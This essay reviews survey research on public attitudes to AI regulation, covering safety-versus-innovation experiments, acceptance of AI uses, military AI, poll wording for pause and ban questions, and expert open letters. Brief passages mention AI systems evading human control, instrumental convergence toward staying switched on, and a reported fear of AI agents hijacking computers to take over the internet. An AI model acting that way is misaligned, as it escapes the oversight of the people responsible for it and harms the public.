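Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose whether safety or innovation should take priority when the two conflict. Knowing that someone is both excited and nervous about AI doesn't tell us which they would choose. The survey, conducted in December 2025, covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

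They used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
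- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents chose between two proposals and then rated both from 1 to 7. One proposal might offer safety rules that firms would write for many countries, and the other might offer innovation rules from a national government. A single choice doesn't show which feature mattered, but a computer assigned the features at random, so across 256,302 proposals the safety ones were as likely as the innovation ones to involve governments or international rules. If people choose safety proposals more often, the word "safety" must be the reason.

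People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation ones, a gap of 12 points. This understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so one safety proposal had to lose to another, or one innovation proposal had to beat another. Those pairs pull both figures towards 50%. If safety wins a share *p* of the remaining 57% of pairs, the gap is

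0.57 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.125

which gives a *p* of about 0.61. When people had to choose between safety and innovation, they took safety roughly six times in ten.

The other two preferences were much weaker. Government involvement and international scope each raised a proposal's chances by about 3 points. The results also varied by country:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
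|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | +3 | No clear preference |
| South Africa | +14 | No clear preference | +7 |
| Brazil | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | +3, uncertain | No clear preference | +5 |
| China | +1, uncertain | +10 | −4 |

The figures are percentage points, and a minus sign means people preferred the alternative. In India and China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg weighted their samples to match each country's population, and some Indians with little schooling counted about 17 times as much as an average respondent, which made the Indian estimate especially uncertain. Without the weights, the preference for safety was statistically significant in both countries. People in both countries probably have a small preference for safety, but the evidence is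 too weak to base an argument on.

The Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI requires regulation, with an average of 5.6 out of 7, and they wanted their own government to regulate it. The study suggests that people in China and India put more weight on growth, and that people in the two leading AI powers have less reason to accept international rules. Both are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them. People in an autocracy may also hesitate to tell a survey company that they would rather leave something to private firms.

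Within countries, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices, but people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job leaned towards safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of these. They were also keener on government involvement. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that the people most likely to write AI rules care somewhat less about safety than the people who will live under them.

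### What a forced choice can show

A forced choice avoids some of the problems with ordinary polls. Respondents can't ask for both safety and innovation, and people who would rate everything highly still have to pick one option. Researchers can also compare the strength of several preferences in the same units. On this evidence, a rule's purpose matters to people about four times as much as who makes it or how many countries it covers.

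The choice was between slogans, however. Hardly anyone objects to "people's safety", and the proposals did not specify how much innovation people would have to give up for it, or what it would cost them. Both options in every pair were forms of regulation, so nobody could choose to leave AI alone. The respondents were thinking about call centres, facial recognition and attack drones, and their answers don't show whether they would halt the training of a more capable model. (Polls that ask about pauses and bans have difficulties of their own.)

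An average also doesn't show how many people hold a view. Safety would win 61% of direct contests if 22% of people always chose it and everyone else chose at random, but also if everyone leaned slightly towards it. Only the first case includes a committed minority who might march for safety.

Many respondents seem to have chosen quickly. Respondents picked the first proposal 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as promising safety did. Random assignment stops this from biasing the results, and the 61% of respondents who passed a strict attention test had slightly stronger preferences than the rest. But a preference barely stronger than the effect of being listed first might not survive a campaign against it.

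Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation and self-regulation by companies, is out of line with what Americans want. The evidence supports this fairly well on safety but weakly on self-regulation, where Americans preferred government regulation by only 3 points.

### Uses that almost everyone rejects

Asking about particular uses of AI avoids some of this vagueness. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 uses, from thanking a chatbot to launching nuclear weapons. In the study, 589 American adults each rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people rated each use.

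Letting an AI system make decisions about launching nuclear bombs scored lowest, with an average of 1.31. If a tenth of the raters had given the neutral score of 4 and everyone else had given 1, the average would have been 1.3, so about nine in ten must have found it unacceptable. Decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles averaged 1.34.

Twelve uses averaged below 2, which by the same arithmetic means that at least two-thirds of the raters found each one unacceptable. They include:

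- a company deliberately giving an AI false training data to bias its results (1.50)
- deciding criminal sentences without human review (1.85)
- a robot looking after young children (1.89)
- a robot performing surgery with no doctor present (1.90)
- flying passenger planes without a pilot on board (1.94)

Most of these take a person out of a decision that could kill or imprison someone. Replacing a worker because an AI does the job more efficiently scored 3.68, close to neutral and higher than a car with no human on board. Job loss may be what people most widely expect from AI, but these Americans were much less willing to call it unacceptable than a machine that sentences criminals. A politician who based a red line on the most common fear would probably choose the wrong one.

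It is harder to tell from the published averages which uses divide people. Predicting crimes before they happen and letting an AI trade stocks on one's behalf both scored exactly 4, which could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half love the idea and half hate it.

The study also asked people to tick whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it made anyone less accountable. Together, these five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in the average ratings. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, so people were considering more than harms and gains. For example, few people considered an AI-enhanced dating profile risky, but most considered it dishonest, and it scored 3.23.

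The 91% may overstate how well the theory works, because someone who already dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities predicted 47%. Even this lower figure suggests that people who disagree about a use often see the same qualities in it, and that a developer who made someone clearly responsible for an AI's decisions might win over some of those who reject it.

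People who had more experience with AI found its uses more acceptable. The researchers suggest that acceptance may grow as more people try AI. But people may be more likely to try uses they already accept. Young Americans have also become more worried while using AI heavily.

### Weapons that act without a person

People's opinions of military AI depend heavily on how its use is described. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries, including Germany. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses were, from 1 to 7. Three did not involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and jamming enemy communications with drones. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting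 attacks during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and liked the fully autonomous system least. The United Kingdom was the only country where that system's average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale, and it was only slightly below, at 3.89. Elsewhere, people on average leaned slightly towards calling it appropriate.

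This looks hard to reconcile with the 1.34 rating that the American respondents gave to AI decisions about conventional missiles. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because defending a battlefield against "enemy units" sounds like protection, while deciding to launch missiles sounds like starting a war. Jungherr and colleagues note that their item described a defensive system, and think that moral objections to autonomous weapons would probably have counted for more if it had described an offensive one. A treaty against "killer robots" would have to cover both kinds, and might lose support once people learned that it banned defensive systems too.

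The best predictor of support for military AI was how much good people thought AI did in general. People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive. Moral objections to machines that kill on their own had almost no effect on support for the six uses overall, but reduced support for the fully autonomous system.

Unexpectedly, people who thought AI was riskier supported its military uses slightly more. They may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army needs it, or they may be people who expect AI to have large effects, both good and bad. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Either way, campaigners can't assume that frightening people about AI will turn them against its use in war.

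Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries. On average, a German and a Chinese respondent differed little more than two Germans did. On this subject at least, a government may find it easier to persuade its neighbours than half of its own citizens.

### AI researchers and the public

AI experts expect more good from AI than the public does. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may know more about what the technology can do, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it.

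*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults in May 2024. It asked both groups the same questions, but only about AI that has feelings. Their forecasts were similar. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such an AI would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%.

The public and researchers disagreed much more about what to do. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers split almost evenly, with 41% for and 40% against. The two groups were closer on safeguards, which 85% of the public and 68% of researchers thought developers should start putting in place now.

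The public was also more likely than the researchers to support a government ban on AI with feelings, but more people opposed a ban (41%) than supported one (31%). Yet more people agreed than disagreed that developers should never build such AI, so some people evidently think nobody should build it but still don't want a law against it.

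## Slow, pause or ban: how poll wording changes the answer

Two polls about limits on AI can seem to conflict even when nobody has changed their mind. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of American adults thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should wait until they can show it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that commissioned the poll, reports in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

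Almost a year later, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported wide support for the bill. Eight days later, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll that asked about speed and about what the government should prioritise.

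| Reported by | Question | Result | Sample | Who ran the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? Answers ranged from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% never or only once safe, 5% as quickly as possible | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, for the institute |
| Common Dreams | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar proposal | 68% support | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Data for Progress, a progressive pollster |
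| CBS News | Slow AI development, or stop it? | Slow it, but don't stop it | The American public, September 2026 | CBS News |
| Labow | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? How important is human control? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly; about 8 in 10 call control extremely or very important | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago |

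### What the headline figures include

The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with those who want a delay. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% would never allow superhuman AI and 34% would allow it once somebody confirmed it was controllable and safe.

The 5% includes only people who chose "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counted 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, including those who wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes. Another 16% were ambiguous. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This figure counts everyone who didn't pick the fastest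 option as an opponent of racing, even people who would have left the matter to the companies or had no opinion. It would have been fairer to compare the 64% with the 16% who were "bought in", which is still a ratio of four to one.

The 68% who supported the Sanders-Casar bill were responding to a description of it. Common Dreams published the figure almost two weeks before Sanders introduced the full text. The proposal also combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so the figure doesn't show how many people wanted only one of them. A voter who hoped for a short pause followed by clear rules could have supported the bill and also told CBS that AI development shouldn't stop.

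Without a middle option, a poll groups people who object for now with people who object permanently. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% were opposed. A year earlier, when the same firm also offered the option of waiting for proof of safety, 30% answered "never". Opinion may have hardened over the year, and registered voters differ from adults in general, but the missing option probably explains much of the gap.

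### How the alternative changes support for a ban

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) provides clearer evidence on wording because it gives the full questions from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The survey described a temporary ban that would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation of AI developers by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%.

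The same people answered both questions, so at least 42% of them chose the ban in one and not in the other. Those answers are consistent if they like safety rules best, a ban second and no rules least. But campaigners could truthfully put support for a ban at 63% or 21%, depending on which side they were on.

A poll about data centres had a similar result. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of respondents would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the data centre's AI systems had to meet safety, security and other standards.

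Supporters of a ban can reasonably object to these comparisons because the survey question assumed that the safeguards would work. It described "guardrails" that would prevent AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, but many people want a ban because they doubt that anyone can build such guardrails. More people might have chosen the ban if the question had mentioned that guardrails can fail.

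### Agreeing with whatever the pollster proposes

Voters in the AI Policy Institute survey seemed much keener to stop AI development when they only had to agree or disagree with a statement. Asked that way, 82% wanted proof of control before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. When they had to choose between a ban on AI more powerful than today's and guardrails, 21% preferred the ban, though it is quite close to what the 82% supported. The wording may explain part of the gap, because "smarter than humans" may sound more alarming than "more powerful than today's".

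Some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame. About 60% of the first group agreed, and so did about 57% of the second.

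The Future of Life Institute's poll shows signs of the same habit. It asked people how much they supported each of several approaches to advanced AI, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause. But regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause, and companies can usually release software without anyone's permission. If at least 64% supported the pause and at least 64% supported regulating AI like software, at least 28% must have supported both. Bryson Gillette found that the pause was the second most popular approach among people who knew least about what AI can do, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development.

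Pollsters can reduce acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given, by asking them to choose between approaches. This is a reason to trust the AI Policy Institute's comparisons more than its 82% figure, even though the answers depend heavily on which alternatives pollsters offer.

### Descriptions, definitions and costs

A question can also give people a reason to answer one way. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84% of respondents agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. A voter who thought the risk was small could not say so without seeming to tell Congress to ignore it.

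Adding detail to a poll question can increase opposition to slowing AI development without reducing support for it. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked Americans whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up. When the question included more detail, 72% still wanted to slow down, but 15% wanted to speed up. The extra detail apparently gave some undecided people a reason to favour speeding up.

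The definition of the technology matters too. The Future of Life Institute's poll described "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled people across many tasks, and "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best of them. Nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, according to 17% of respondents, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. Many polls don't define the technology. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that six in ten voters thought AI was moving too quickly, but the question was about the *use* of AI. A parent who dislikes chatbots in schools could agree without having any view on which models OpenAI should train next.

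Most polls also leave out the downsides of limiting AI, and mentioning downsides can lower support. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein. When Pew added to the question that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour.

Opponents of AI limits most often warn about losing to China. An older survey by America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, but that the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI could soften their support. TIME reported a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing China. These results can both be right, since "careful" sounds compatible with winning and "limit" doesn't. The AI Policy Institute's June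 survey described the danger more fully. It asked about shared international safety standards and told respondents that these could slow American progress while China continued without restrictions. Even so, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them.

Falling behind China is only one possible downside of slowing AI. Almost no American polls ask how many years people would wait for a cancer drug, or how much economic growth they would give up, for safer technology. Noetel's Australian survey was more specific, proposing a ten-year delay.

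### Answers made up on the spot

People will give opinions about things they have never considered. In the late 1970s, researchers in Cincinnati asked residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion.

Superintelligence is at least a real proposal, but many respondents probably hadn't thought about it before a pollster asked. In February 2026, 48% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. Another 48% had heard or read only a little. Both figures are for AI in general, not superintelligence.

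Offering "not sure" as an answer seems to make little difference to how many people say AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which offered it, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". In the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone picked a speed, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people without a firm opinion mostly choose "about right" or "too slow" when they have to pick a speed, and that the majority who say "too fast" are not just guessing.

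It isn't certain what people mean when they tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Someone can sincerely feel that way without having considered whether the remedy should be a law, a pause or better training for workers.

### Three years of questions about speed

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI and other possible minds, asked about the pace of AI development in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It found that 49% of Americans thought the pace was too fast, 30% thought it was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain.

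Pew's question from February 2026 is a reasonable comparison because it also let people say they weren't sure. The share who think AI is moving too fast was 14 points higher, while the share who were unsure had hardly changed. Some of the increase could come from differences between the two surveys, but it is large enough that much of it probably reflects a real change in opinion.

Small changes from one month to the next mean much less. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, when it asked a similar question, only Democrats reached 71%, with Republicans at 66% and independents at 59%. In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of voters in which only half said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's 64% came less than two weeks later. These polls asked different people different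 questions, so a newspaper that listed the figures in order could wrongly report that public concern had collapsed and then recovered.

The AIMS survey also asked about outright bans on advanced AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the 2023 answers and found that people were more likely to support both slowdowns and bans if they saw more risk in AI or trusted the government, and less likely if they trusted AI companies. Many Americans who fear AI don't trust the government to control it, so a poll that names a federal agency as the enforcer may find less support than one that says only that AI "should not be developed".

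### Whether voters care enough to act on it

A large majority may support a policy without caring much about it. Suppose 680 of 1,000 voters support a ban on superintelligence and 320 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the ban gains about 14 votes and loses 32, and so has good reason to avoid the subject even though the poll shows 68% support.

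Two polls from 2026 suggest that voters considered AI important, but neither shows where it ranked against prices, health care or immigration. A Fox News poll found that voters saw AI regulation as urgent, though people can call any number of issues urgent. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue and 15% expected it to become less important, but expecting an issue to grow is different from voting on it. The AP-NORC question about human control has the same limitation. About as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and nobody had to choose between the two.

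Politicians seemed to think that voters cared more about data centres than about superintelligence. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that potential Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's proposal, while midterm candidates in both parties had been quicker to embrace a pause on data centres. It cited a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed building a data centre in their community. Perhaps people are more likely to vote on data centres because they can see them and may blame them for their electricity bills, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet.

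### How well the majorities survive rewording

Advocates of AI limits reply that a majority supports limits however the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Several of the questions included the main arguments against oversight. The institute concedes that the size of the majority depends on the question, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version.

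This is good evidence that Americans want some oversight of advanced AI, but it would be stronger if each of the eight questions had gone to a separate sample. One group of people from online panels answered all eight, and anyone who noticed the theme may have tried to answer consistently. The sample's age pattern also looks unusual. Concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over, whereas Fortune reported that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll. The two surveys asked different questions, but the opposite patterns are a reason not to rely on either sample alone.

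More than one poll has found public support for oversight. The Quinnipiac poll found even wider support for independent safety standards. Organisations with no obvious stake in the outcome, such as Pew and the Associated Press, also found majorities who thought AI was moving too fast. Sponsors with a cause influence polls mostly by choosing the questions and the headline figure, which can't explain results from pollsters who have no cause.

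The advocates' reply works much less well for a ban. All eight of the AI Policy Institute's questions were about oversight, and support for its temporary ban fell by two-thirds when respondents could choose safety rules instead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* took the Future of Life Institute's poll as confirmation that opinions on superintelligence were changing, and accurately described the 64% as people who oppose building it at least until it is safe. Those people agree that nobody should build it now, but the June survey suggests that many would not still want a prohibition if a regulator offered to test each system first.

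Voters preferred either form of regulation to none. Only 8% chose no regulation over safety rules, and only 17% chose it over a ban, even though a ban was the option they liked least when a compromise was available.

### What a fair question would contain

CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, showed people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before asking whether they supported it. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties, while 74% to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. At least a third of respondents must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing. After seeing the arguments, 74% supported the treaty, with no significant difference between political parties.

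A poll about prohibiting superintelligence could do the same. It would define the system, give the best argument on each side, say who would enforce the law and when it would end, and include the main alternatives with their drawbacks. For example:

> Some companies want to build AI that would do better than human experts at nearly all intellectual work. People in favour say it could cure diseases, and that other countries may build it first. People against say that nobody knows how to control it, and that it could cause a catastrophe. What should Congress do?
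>
> - Ban it permanently, even if that means giving up its benefits
> - Ban it until a federal regulator finds that people can control it, even if that takes decades
> - Allow companies to build it if they pass government safety tests, although the tests might miss some dangers
> - Add no new limits, and rely on companies and existing laws
> - Not sure

The pollster should vary the order of the arguments and of the first four answers, since people favour whatever comes first. Half the sample could answer without seeing the arguments, to show how much the arguments change people's answers. The pollster could then ask those who chose a ban whether they would still want it if China refused to join, and ask everyone whether they would vote against a candidate who disagreed with them.

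## Expert warnings, incidents and messages that change minds

Rewording a poll question changes people's answers but not their opinions. Since 2023, researchers and executives have tried to change opinions about AI through public appeals. Academics and campaigners led the early appeals, but by 2026 the people building the most capable systems were making their own.

| Date | Who made the appeal | What they wanted | When development would slow |
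|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Academics, technologists and campaigners | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At once |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and heads of AI companies | For the world to make the risk of extinction a priority | No request |
| October 2025 | More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates | A ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public are ready to lift it | At once, for superintelligence |
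| July 2026 | 1,224 employees of AI companies | Tools for slowing development | Later, if necessary |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk | Slower progress, outside evaluators and international limits | At once, but mostly if others join |

### From a pause to pacing

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies would not pause on their own. The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company that July.

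The May 2023 statement, quoted in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no policy, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with it. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

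The signatories of October 2025 asked for much more. According to the Center for AI Safety, they included religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. They wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must hold, neither scientists nor the public could lift the ban alone. The ban is formally temporary, but nobody defined "broad" or "strong" or said who would decide whether the conditions had been met. In the institute's own poll, 30% of Americans never wanted superhuman AI, so buy-in could not easily exceed 70%.

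Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the signatories had not explained how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

Nine months later Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about those details. The letter, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, which means deliberately slowing it without stopping it. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a neutral body that could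 check whether every company was really slowing down.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The other 96% or so did not necessarily disagree, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior employees, and the staff totals, which came from LinkedIn, probably include people in sales and accounts.

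The letter's cautious wording attracted signatories but weakened its message. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that it opens by saying a better future "is not guaranteed", when some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%. If engineers disagreed that much about whether a bridge would collapse, Soares wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi also wanted blunter language, but thought the letter went about as far as it could without losing important signatories.

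Amodei went further on 12 September and called for an immediate slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he fears a swarm of AI agents could, within 6 to 12 months, use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He committed Anthropic to one step without waiting for its rivals: letting outside evaluators work inside the company much as employees do, with office passes and company laptops. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

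For the rest of his plan, Amodei wanted the leading companies, with help from democratic governments, to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. ABC News reported that he also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty, starting with the easiest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

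### Whether expert agreement persuades people

The organizers of these appeals hoped the signatories' names would influence readers. Psychologists who study opinion on climate change explain how that could work with a theory called the gateway belief model. In this model, people who hear that nearly all scientists agree on a claim raise their estimate of how many do. That makes them more likely to believe the claim and worry about it, which in turn makes them more willing to support action.

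Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, found evidence for this chain in an experiment with 1,104 Americans, which tested the message that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that people are changing the climate.

A larger experiment suggests that the message changes people's estimates of scientific agreement much more than their own beliefs or worry. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gave the same message to some of its 10,527 participants, who had guessed on average that about 85% of scientists agreed. It measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers. The effect was 0.47 on people's estimates of scientific agreement, but only 0.06 to 0.10 on their own beliefs and 0.05 on worry.

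Compared with someone who did not read the message, someone who did will give the higher estimate of agreement about 63% of the time, but will have the stronger belief in climate change only 52% or 53% of the time. If the message had no effect, both figures would be 50%. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.

*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports a similar result for vaccination. Consensus messages raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points, but there was no evidence that this increased support for vaccination. Encouragingly, the message in the climate experiment corrected estimates most among right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists.

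Campaigners against dangerous AI can't point to an expert consensus like the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

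Most AI experts think catastrophe deserves concern, but the typical researcher thinks extinction is unlikely, so campaigners and their opponents can both cite expert opinion truthfully. Although experts can reject an argument they know well, some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of the 111 experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

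Public disagreement among experts weakens their warnings. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes earlier studies in which news reports that gave sceptics too much space lowered people's estimate of scientific agreement. Such reports are misleading about climate change, but a journalist who quotes both sides on AI is being accurate, because experts do disagree. Readers may also struggle to judge whom to believe. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a dissenting scientist could substantially change participants' trust and beliefs. Participants paid little attention to signs of a conflict of interest, and nearly everyone prominent in the AI debate has one.

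Americans also view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, mainly because they doubt that AI scientists are prudent. This doubt could weaken AI scientists' reassurances at least as much as their warnings, since people who think the scientists are careless are unlikely to trust their claim that everything is under control.

The gateway model has at least partly worked for AI, but with messages about its benefits rather than its dangers. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which people who heard that scientists agreed about AI's benefits became more hopeful, which increased their support for AI research. Supporters of fast development can therefore also cite expert agreement. Expert warnings probably do more to make people aware of a serious dispute than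 to win votes for a particular law.

### What happens when people read a warning

Some researchers who work on bias and misinformation have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments on 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

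The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 would result if a quarter of readers raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. It rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People in all groups still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

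This is good evidence against the idea that one fear displaces another in a reader's mind. It does not cover parliaments and funding agencies, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and ministers have limited time for competing concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also looked at policy and public debate and found the idea largely unsupported there, since attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown.

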